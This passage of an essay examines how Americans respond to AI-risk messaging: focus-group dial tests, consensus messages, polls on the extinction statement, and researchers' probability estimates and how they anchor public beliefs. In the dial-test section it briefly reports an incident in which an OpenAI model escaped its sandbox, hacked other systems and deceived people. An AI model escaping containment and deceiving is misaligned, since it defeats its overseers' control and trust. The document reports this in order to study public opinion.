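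The closest poll is Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers in March and April. One question quoted Musk as saying that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether respondents trusted him to manage the risk. A majority did not, though the warning made an impression on many of them. Several pointed out, without prompting, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. A significant minority thought Musk's intelligence and record made him better suited than most to manage the risk.

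People could take that contradiction to mean that the company heads don't believe their own warnings, or that they believe them and are reckless. The question covered only managing the risk, so the answers don't show how many people held each view.

Another Slingshot question quoted an unnamed AI executive saying that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and 48% of people expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Everyone heard the same quotation, so the share might have been just as high if it had been attributed to an economist.

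Pollsters could measure the quantities in the table fairly directly by asking how likely the head of an AI company would be to warn of catastrophe if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The gap between the two answers would be more informative than a choice between "sincere" and "marketing", because respondents might reasonably believe a warning is both.

### The Engagious dial tests

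The most direct evidence on how Americans respond to these executives' warnings comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-by-moment reactions while scripts arguing for safety rules on AI played.

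In the first round, the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of the companies that provide the technology, Musk, Altman and Amodei, had warned of them. Liberals found this against-interest argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

More details of the attack on Hugging Face came out between the two rounds. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Future risks dismissed as conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible, and participants compared the incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

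From this, Engagious concluded that the most effective message starts with present problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then describes the Hugging Face incident, moves on to future catastrophes and ends with specific rules:

- government tests of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
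- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

In the first round, people had supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so winning their support did not require persuading them of the danger. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government was competent to enforce them.

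The tests are only weak evidence that company heads are poor messengers for conservatives. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores. If each group had ten people, each round would have included 20 conservatives, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The true precision would probably be lower, because people in a focus group hear each other's comments and may come to agree.

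Participants were also not randomly assigned to the two scripts. One was tested in July and the other in August, so differences in who was recruited or what was in the news could have affected the results. Engagious had changed other parts of the script as well. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics less resistant. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Participants who had agreed with the earlier parts of the script may have been more willing to accept what came next.

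Even the difference between liberals and conservatives in the first round may have little to do with the messengers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If conservatives were already less worried in July, they might have resisted the same claim from anyone. Musk, one of the three people named, had backed Trump in the 2024 election, so one might have expected his name, at least, to appeal to conservatives.

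The larger problem is that the two rounds compared a prediction with a break-in that had already happened. These are different kinds of evidence, and the break-in might also have outperformed a warning from Hinton or a panel of Nobel laureates. It was also news to most participants, whereas Musk has been warning about AI for more than a decade. To learn whether the executives weakened the first script, Engagious would have had to keep the rest of that script and attribute the warning to someone else or to no one.

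The tests also can't show whether the executives' warnings would have helped in the second round, because Engagious removed them when it added the break-in. Altman's warning might sound different to people who have just learned that a model built by his company escaped its sandbox.

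## Signed statements and claims of expert agreement

People can hardly suspect several hundred scientists with different employers of promoting OpenAI, as they might suspect Altman. A long list of signatures also gives people more reason to believe a statement, since hundreds of experts are less likely than one to be mistaken or eccentric. Much of the experimental work on claims of expert agreement deals with climate change, where researchers have explained how such a claim might change people's minds.

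### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model describes how learning about scientific agreement might change a person's opinions. In the model, if someone reads that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, their perceived consensus rises, meaning they think more scientists agree. Since they take agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are right, they become surer that the climate is changing and that people are the cause, and they worry more. This makes them want society to do more about it. Perceived consensus is called the "gateway" because the message affects these beliefs, worry and support for action through it.

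Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw the 97% figure in different forms, such as a plain sentence or a pie chart, and an eleventh read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points compared with the unrelated news.

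The later steps were much smaller. People whose estimate of the consensus rose by ten points tended to become 1.2 points surer that climate change was happening, 1.5 points surer that human activity was causing it and about 1 point more worried. Each extra point of worry went with 0.19 points more support for action, and the two beliefs added a little to that support. Across all these links, the 12.8-point rise in estimated consensus implies a rise of about 1.3 points in worry and half a point in support.

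### Do worry and support really rise?

*The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), a reanalysis of the same data, objects that the 2015 paper compared the message with the unrelated news only at the first step and pooled the two groups when it reported changes in worry and support. Its later links were correlations, which show that people who raised one answer tended to raise another, but not that the message caused the changes. When the reanalysis separated the groups, they differed by 2.5 points on worry, 2.5 on support for action and 1.3 on belief in climate change, and none of these differences was significant.

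The objection is sound, but the failure to find effects is weak evidence that the message had none. With 11 groups, only about 100 people can have read the unrelated news. Judging by the reanalysis's test statistics, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 points in worry and 6 points in support, several times the differences the model predicts.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, therefore ran the experiment again with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. To hide its purpose, they also asked about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told people that the message came at random from a large database. This time they compared the two groups on every outcome:

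| Outcome | Rise with message | Rise without | Published effect size | Difference in standard deviations of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0 to 100) | 16.81 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Global warming is happening (1 to 7) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Humans are causing it (1 to 7) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Worry (1 to 7) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action (1 to 7) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

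Every difference was statistically significant. The published effect sizes are each difference divided by the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the answers themselves. The last column uses the standard deviation of the answers, which makes the results easier to compare with other experiments. By that measure, the message raised worry by a twentieth of a standard deviation.

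*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), a larger experiment with 10,527 participants, found the same small effect on worry. The message raised worry by 0.05 standard deviations and perceived consensus by 0.47, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put the message inside a news article, where it raised perceived consensus among their 1,048 participants but changed no other climate attitude.

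The first step of the model is therefore well established, but the last is doubtful. Even the 2019 result on support comes from a vague question, whether people "should be doing more or less" about climate change, and answering "more" doesn't commit anyone to supporting a tax or a law. The effects may also fade. In an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov, described in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, people who read a consensus message became more certain that humans were causing climate change, but six months later their certainty had returned to its original level.

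Some critics suspect that even the first step is an artefact, because people who have just read "97%" may only be repeating it. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* found that the message still had an effect when the analysis attributed every answer at or near 97% to memory or a wish to please the experimenter. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than other participants did, which one wouldn't expect if they were only repeating a number.

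A consensus message about AI might do better. The 27-country test found larger effects on perceived consensus among people who hadn't encountered the message before, and few people have probably heard a figure for what AI scientists think. But if the message raised worry by only 0.05 standard deviations, an experiment that measured worry once, afterward, would need about 6,300 people per group to detect the effect reliably.

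### Agreement that AI can do good

Two preregistered experiments have applied the model to AI, using positive messages about the technology. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published online in *Science Communication* in February 2026, reports that consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and with more hope, which replaces worry in the climate version of the model. Through these beliefs and hope, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

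The strength of each route depended on collective scientific efficacy, the researchers' term for how well people think scientists can work together. The messages worked more through beliefs among people who rated this ability low, and more through hope among those who rated it high. One explanation is that people who doubt scientists will manage to deliver useful AI have less reason to be hopeful, even if they accept that it would be useful.

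These are indirect effects, which can appear even when people who read a message end up no more supportive overall than those who didn't, which was the problem with the 2015 climate paper.

The result may not carry over to warnings, for several reasons. Faith in scientists' ability to cooperate could have the opposite effect, because someone who thinks scientists work well together may expect them to solve the problem and so worry less. Scientists who praise AI research are also praising their own work, whereas those who warn about it may seem to be speaking against their own interest or exaggerating AI's power. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that a consensus message gives people information about the scientists as well as their subject. If people read that most AI scientists think their own technology could kill everyone, they might conclude that these scientists are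 honest or reckless.

The most important difference is that AI researchers agree that AI can do good. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 1% of the researchers they surveyed thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, and that 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. A message saying that experts agree on AI's benefits can therefore be accurate, but it is much harder to write an accurate message about expert agreement on catastrophe.

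### Polls on the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the extinction statement in June 2023, days after its publication, while 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Asked instead whether they supported the statement, 58% did and 22% opposed it. In July, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, then a new think tank, and 70% agreed with the statement (*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*).

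Rethink Priorities says it showed people the sentence but doesn't mention a list of names. The AI Policy Institute doesn't say in its announcement whether it told voters who had signed. Some respondents would have known from the news, but the polls didn't record which ones.

Neither poll can show how much the signatories' names affected agreement, because neither compared people who saw the names with people who didn't. People may agree because they find the sentence sensible, since its only claim is that extinction risk should be a priority alongside others. The 11-point gap between the polls doesn't isolate the names' effect either, because the polls used different panels, and one covered all adults while the other covered only voters. An experiment would need about 1,500 people who see the list of signatories and 1,500 who don't to reliably detect that the list raised agreement from 59%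 to 64%.

Here too, many people agreed with the statement without trusting technology executives to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of voters did not trust them to do so, which means at least 52% both lacked that trust and agreed with the statement.

### Why some people disagreed

If distrust of the signatories put people off, it might show up in the reasons they gave for disagreeing. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a second survey, in which 342 people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence explained why. Researchers sorted the answers by theme, and one answer could count towards several:

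| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Distrust of the signatories is not among the themes. The closest remark, "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", mocks those who worry about AI but doesn't accuse them of having a commercial motive.

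This is weak evidence that people trusted the signatories. Respondents who see only a sentence have little reason to comment on who signed it. The survey also took place in 2023, before Sacks, Trump and others had put much effort into attacking the warnings. Rethink Priorities points out that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones afterwards.

The answers do suggest where signatures could help. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton has no special authority on how AI compares with a pandemic, but an experimenter could tell these people that the signatories include specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. An AI scientist's name should matter more to someone who believes that machines only do what people program them to do. It would probably do little to persuade the largest group, who said that other problems mattered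 more, because they can accept everything Hinton says about AI and still rank it below those problems. This objection was more common among younger people. Of the disagreeing respondents below the median age, 43.3% raised it, often citing climate change, compared with 27.8% of the older ones.

### What AI researchers actually think

The climate message gives a proportion, while a list of signatures gives only a number. The 400 or so scientists who joined Hinton and Bengio's call in October 2026 can sound like a large share of the field to readers who don't know its size. To find people to survey, O’Donovan and colleagues at University College London counted 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted to one online archive in about four years. Four hundred is roughly a quarter of one percent of that total. Most of the others were probably never asked to sign, so the list can't show whether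 they agree with the warning.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in June and July 2024, and 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Hype (5.1%) also ranked above existential risk. The total for existential risk rises to at most 12% if it includes answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment.

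The team's own article about the survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". That overstates the result, which shows that few researchers put extinction first but not how many take it seriously. Respondents could name only one worry, and a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

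The sample may also be unrepresentative. More than nine in ten of the 99,516 people invited did not take part, and they may have been more or less worried than those who did. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share of invitees who began the questionnaire. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of a rival survey of AI researchers, gives 4%, apparently because it counts only the 4,260 people (4.3%) whose answers the team analysed.

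In a smaller survey that dealt more directly with catastrophe, Field found that 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and that 43% agreed such risks were "generally overstated". The two figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. They hold the reasonable view that the danger deserves attention but gets too much. Campaigners and critics could therefore each count these people as supporting their side.

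Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that may escape control. The camps also differ in what they have read. Hinton's argument that a system may form dangerous subgoals is known in the research literature as instrumental convergence, and 63% of Field's experts had at most heard the term. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to read the arguments.

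This makes it hard to say whose agreement should count. The researchers who know these arguments best are mostly safety researchers, who may have chosen that work because they were already worried. On Field's five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Readers might discount a consensus among safety researchers because of this possible self-selection. Polling all AI researchers avoids that problem but includes many who have never studied the question.

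### Many, most or all

Reports of expert opinion on AI risk often run together three claims: that many experts warn of catastrophe, that most give it a non-trivial chance, and that experts agree about it. Different questions to researchers produce very different levels of support:

| Statement or question | Share of researchers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed | Field |
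| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% agreed | Field |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | half said 5% or more | AI Impacts |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agreed | Field |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% agreed | Field |
| The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3.4% said existential risk | O’Donovan and colleagues |

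It is true that many experts warn. Hundreds have signed their names, among them some of the most distinguished in the field.

Whether most experts see a non-trivial chance of extinction from AI depends on what counts as non-trivial. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a figure of at least 5%, though some researchers object to how the survey phrased its questions. A 5% chance of extinction is hardly trivial, so "about half" is safe and "most" slightly overstates the result. "Most" is easier to defend if a 1% chance is enough.

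The claim that "experts agree" is false if it means they agree that catastrophe is likely, or even on roughly how likely it is. The AI Policy Institute wrote on its website that AI leaders were "unanimously sounding the alarm", and cited the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. But those are only three company heads, and the head of Meta had not signed. The closest these surveys come to agreement is Field's 77%, which concerns what researchers should pay attention to and comes from only 111 people, about a tenth of those invited. All the surveys in the table predate the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of autumn 2026, so researchers may be more worried now.

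An accurate message could also lower worry. The 97% message works by correcting people who had guessed too low, by about 12 points on average in the 27-country test. Another version of the message in that test added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, which is closer to a warning about AI because it concerns severity. The addition made no difference, probably in part because people had already guessed about 84%. If years of headlines have led people to think that nearly all AI scientists fear extinction, telling them that half put the chance of extinction at 5% or more would reduce the perceived consensus.

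### When the audience also hears dissenters

Real audiences seldom hear only one side, and in climate research, hearing from sceptics reduces perceived consensus. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites earlier studies that produced this effect with claims by sceptical organisations, news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space, or a video alleging a climate conspiracy. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite studies in which a consensus message persuaded people less once somebody contested it.

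The effect on worry is less clear. In PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, Sander van der Linden said of newer experiments that misinformation about the consensus undermined support for action, but that it was hard to predict which beliefs or emotions it would change. The experiments used unrepresentative samples and tested only one kind of misinformation.

Most of this research concerns people who misrepresent an existing consensus, but experts genuinely disagree about AI risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. A journalist who quotes LeCun after Hinton is therefore not creating a false balance. An experiment that tested Hinton's warning alone would probably overstate its effect on people who usually hear a reply.

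Dissent should arguably matter less for a warning of catastrophe than for a claim that the climate is changing, because people can worry about a disaster without thinking it probable. In the earlier example, a disinterested scientist's warning raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 40%. Suppose a second scientist, equally trusted and independent of the first, then dismisses the danger. If the listener expects such a dismissal with probability 0.4 when the danger is real and 0.9 when it isn't, the estimate falls to about 23%. This reverses more than half of the increase, but the estimate is still more than twice its original level.

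People may instead see one expert on each side as cancelling each other out and return to their earlier view, or decide that nothing needs doing until the experts agree. An experiment could test this by having some people read Hinton's warning, others read it together with LeCun's reply, and others read neither. If those who read both were no more worried than those who read neither, that would suggest a warning loses its effect when a news report also quotes someone who disagrees.

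## Quoting researchers' median probability of catastrophe

Journalists who can't say that experts agree about AI risk can still quote a number. In September 2026 CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, based on one person's estimate. The most familiar figure comes from a 2023 survey, in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5%. People often cite this figure to justify concern about extinction, which makes sense if their audience has a lower one in mind, but many people seem to have a higher one.

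### Where the 5% comes from

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The means below come from the paper's 2024 version.

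| What causes the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

All respondents also answered a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

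The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. If five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16%. Both numbers accurately summarize the same answers, so a journalist can report either without misquoting anyone.

Researchers gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from losing control of AI (second row of the table) than to a catastrophe from AI advances in general (first row). The second can't be more probable, because it is only one way the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. Naming a cause apparently made catastrophe seem more likely, perhaps because it was easier to imagine.

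### The dispute over the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

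The objection about assuming high-level machine intelligence applies to the broad question. The three questions in the table don't make that assumption, and they produced higher means. As for van Erven's complaint, the version that came closest to specifying a mechanism got the highest estimates, so a more specific survey might have produced more alarming headlines.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts later responded to the suspicion that worried researchers had been more likely to take part. It noted that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median probability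 of 5%.

This is a good reply to doubts about who answered, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich. Someone who has never thought about extinction may be especially likely to assume that a risk worth asking about can't be close to zero. AI Impacts acknowledges that wording affects the answers, and that some respondents may have been thinking mostly of severe disempowerment, in which case headlines about a 5% chance of extinction are misleading.

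The most extreme effect of wording appeared in a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor approaching a million depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

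AI Impacts doubts that its respondents said 5% when they meant one in a million, because 0% or 1% would have been a more natural answer. That seems right for AI researchers, most of whom work with probabilities. The argument is weaker for the general public, whose own estimates are the starting point for any test of the 5% figure.

### Later surveys and other numbers

The 5% is also three years old. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they don't seem to have appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so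 the comparison only weakly suggests that researchers have become more worried, and wanting to slow down doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe.

In late 2025, an MIT project asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons in between. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations carry on as they are. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Even with cost-effective precautions by governments and organisations, the experts put all 24 risks above 5%.

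These figures are larger than 5% and cover only five years, but they describe a much smaller disaster. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses counts as a catastrophe. The panel was also different because it included people who work on AI risk for safety institutes, governments and banks. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise what experts believe and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

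Anyone who wants to tell the public what experts think can therefore choose among many accurate numbers. "Superforecasters" in this table are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

| Who gave the figure | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same study | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
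| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| The same researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 16.2% (mean) |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

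The 2026 forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In it, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%. Telling people the experts' figure for this smaller event should raise their estimates, but the evidence suggests that telling them the experts' figure for extinction would lower their estimates.

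People can also get a figure from a chatbot instead of an expert. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Participants who asked a chatbot before an experiment may already have a number in mind.

### Five hundred people and eleven arguments

The only public test of the experts' figure seems to be in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Grace and Nathan Young were compiling a list of arguments that AI is dangerous, and wanted to know whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. They call the result "small and scrappy" and say it lacked careful analysis or error checking.

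Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

Ten of the eleven were genuine arguments, which Grace and Young (2024) set out in a few lines each in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI "species" with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. Another is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. The eleventh was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

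The starting estimates were high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. The first poll presented each argument with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. The main poll left out the counterarguments, and 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The genuine arguments raised the estimate by an average of 1.3 percentage points.

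The arguments that did best described familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous technologies spreading, events moving too fast to control, or powerful people creating a future that others would hate. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of adversary did less well. The music argument ranked third from bottom for raising estimates but third from top for compellingness, which may have been because people simply agreed that AI will change music. Compellingness ratings are a poor guide to persuasion. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

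The argument from expert opinion did worst. The argument was that AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists are best placed to judge the risk, and that the median members of these groups often give a "substantial" chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. A commenter on the results quotes the poll as using 5% as its example of a substantial chance, but Grace and Young's published list has 0.4% to 5%.

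### How a quoted 5% can lower an estimate

The same commenter suggested that people had moved their own estimates towards the experts' number. For most of them that meant moving down. A simple formula describes this:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (quoted number − old estimate)

Here w is the weight on advice, the fraction of the distance to the quoted number that a person moves. At w = 0 they ignore the number, and at w = 1 they adopt it. With w = 0.2, an illustrative value, the formula gives these results for three starting points:

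| Starting estimate | After reading that the median is 5% | After reading that the mean is 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (the mean in the poll) | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| 11% (the median in the poll) | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 4.0% |

The typical respondent, whose estimate is 11%, becomes slightly less pessimistic after reading the researchers' median and slightly more pessimistic after reading their mean, even though both figures come from the same survey.

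The choice of average can also determine whether an experimenter reports that a message raised or lowered perceived risk. If everyone in the poll had read the 16% figure and moved their estimate a fifth of the way towards it, the mean estimate would have fallen from 24% to 22.4%, while the median would have risen from 11% to 12%.

Even a small weight on the quoted number can cancel an argument's effect. If the expert-opinion argument had contained no number, it might have raised estimates by 1.3 points, like the average argument. Participants' initial estimates averaged 19 points above 5%, so giving the 5% figure a weight of about 0.07 would cancel that gain. If participants instead saw the range of 0.4% to 5% and took its midpoint, the same weight would lower their estimates slightly more.

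### Anchoring and learning

Moving towards a quoted number can be a mistake or a sensible response. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, so the difference was due to anchoring alone.

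Unlike the wheel, researchers' estimates of AI risk are evidence about that risk. Someone who says 24% and thinks AI researchers know more about the subject has a good reason to lower their estimate after learning that half of those researchers say 5% or less. If they trust the researchers much more than themselves, they should move much further than a fifth of the way to 5%.

Psychologists study this with experiments on advice-taking, in which people make an estimate, see someone else's and then revise their own. They typically move only about 30% of the way toward the other estimate, often less than they should to be most accurate. But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that people commonly either keep their own answer or adopt the other person's outright, which can't be seen from the average. In the AI Impacts poll, a weight of 0.2 could therefore mean that one person in five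 switched to 5% and everyone else stayed put. This would fit with the main poll, in which 65% of participants didn't move.

Anchoring and learning could produce the same overall fall in estimates in the group that reads the researchers' figure, but they should affect different people. If people are learning, their response should depend on what they already believed about researchers' views. Among people who say 24%, someone who already knows that researchers say about 5% has presumably taken this into account and shouldn't move. Someone who had assumed that researchers say 50% should move down, and someone who had assumed that they dismiss the idea of catastrophe might reasonably move up. Anchoring should pull all three towards 5%. An experimenter could test which explanation fits better by asking people to guess the median researcher's answer before showing them the figure.

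### Other reasons the expert argument might have come last

Chance is the simplest explanation for the small fall in estimates after the expert-opinion argument. With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each one. If changes in people's estimates had a standard deviation of ten points (a guess), the average change for each argument would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even if every argument really raised estimates by 1.3 points, the lowest of the eleven averages would typically be about −1.1. Grace and Young also hadn't predicted that the expert-opinion argument would come last, which is a reason to be more sceptical of the result than if they had set out to test it.

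Participants answered with a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges, and the format affected their answers. People who used sliders changed their answers much more in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Those who used buttons gave lower first estimates. Young suggested that seeing options such as "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers feel acceptable.

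The answer buttons may have caused a particular problem for a message that quotes 5%, because 5% is the border between two of them. AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, which is about 11% for the 5–25% button and about 2% for the 1–5% button. Someone who lowered their estimate from 6% to 5% after reading the experts' figure might have pressed the lower button the second time, and a change of one percentage point would have been recorded as a fall of nine. This calculation may also explain the median starting estimate of 11%, if the middle respondent pressed the 5–25% button.

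People's first answers may also have been higher than their real beliefs. The commenter who proposed the pull towards 5% suspected this, because the world would look very different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe. The Rethink Priorities survey also suggests this, since respondents reported little everyday worry despite a median estimate of 15%. If so, quoting the 5% figure might work like Young's buttons, by showing people that a small answer is respectable.

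Answers could fall without any anchoring if the first ones were inflated. People who really believed the probability was 1% would drop to about 1% once they felt free to say so. With a weight between 0 and 1, neither anchoring nor learning moves anyone past the quoted 5%, so many people falling from above 5% to well below it would be a sign that their first answers had been inflated.

Simple distrust of experts can explain why this argument did less well than others, but it probably doesn't explain a fall in the average estimate. Like suspicion of company heads, it gives people a reason to ignore the message but seldom a reason to lower their estimates. If people reacted against the researchers by moving away from 5%, those who started at 24% would raise their estimates.

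The argument is also the only one of the ten that includes no reason why AI would be dangerous, which could have put it near the bottom of the list whatever probability it contained.

### A design that separates the explanations

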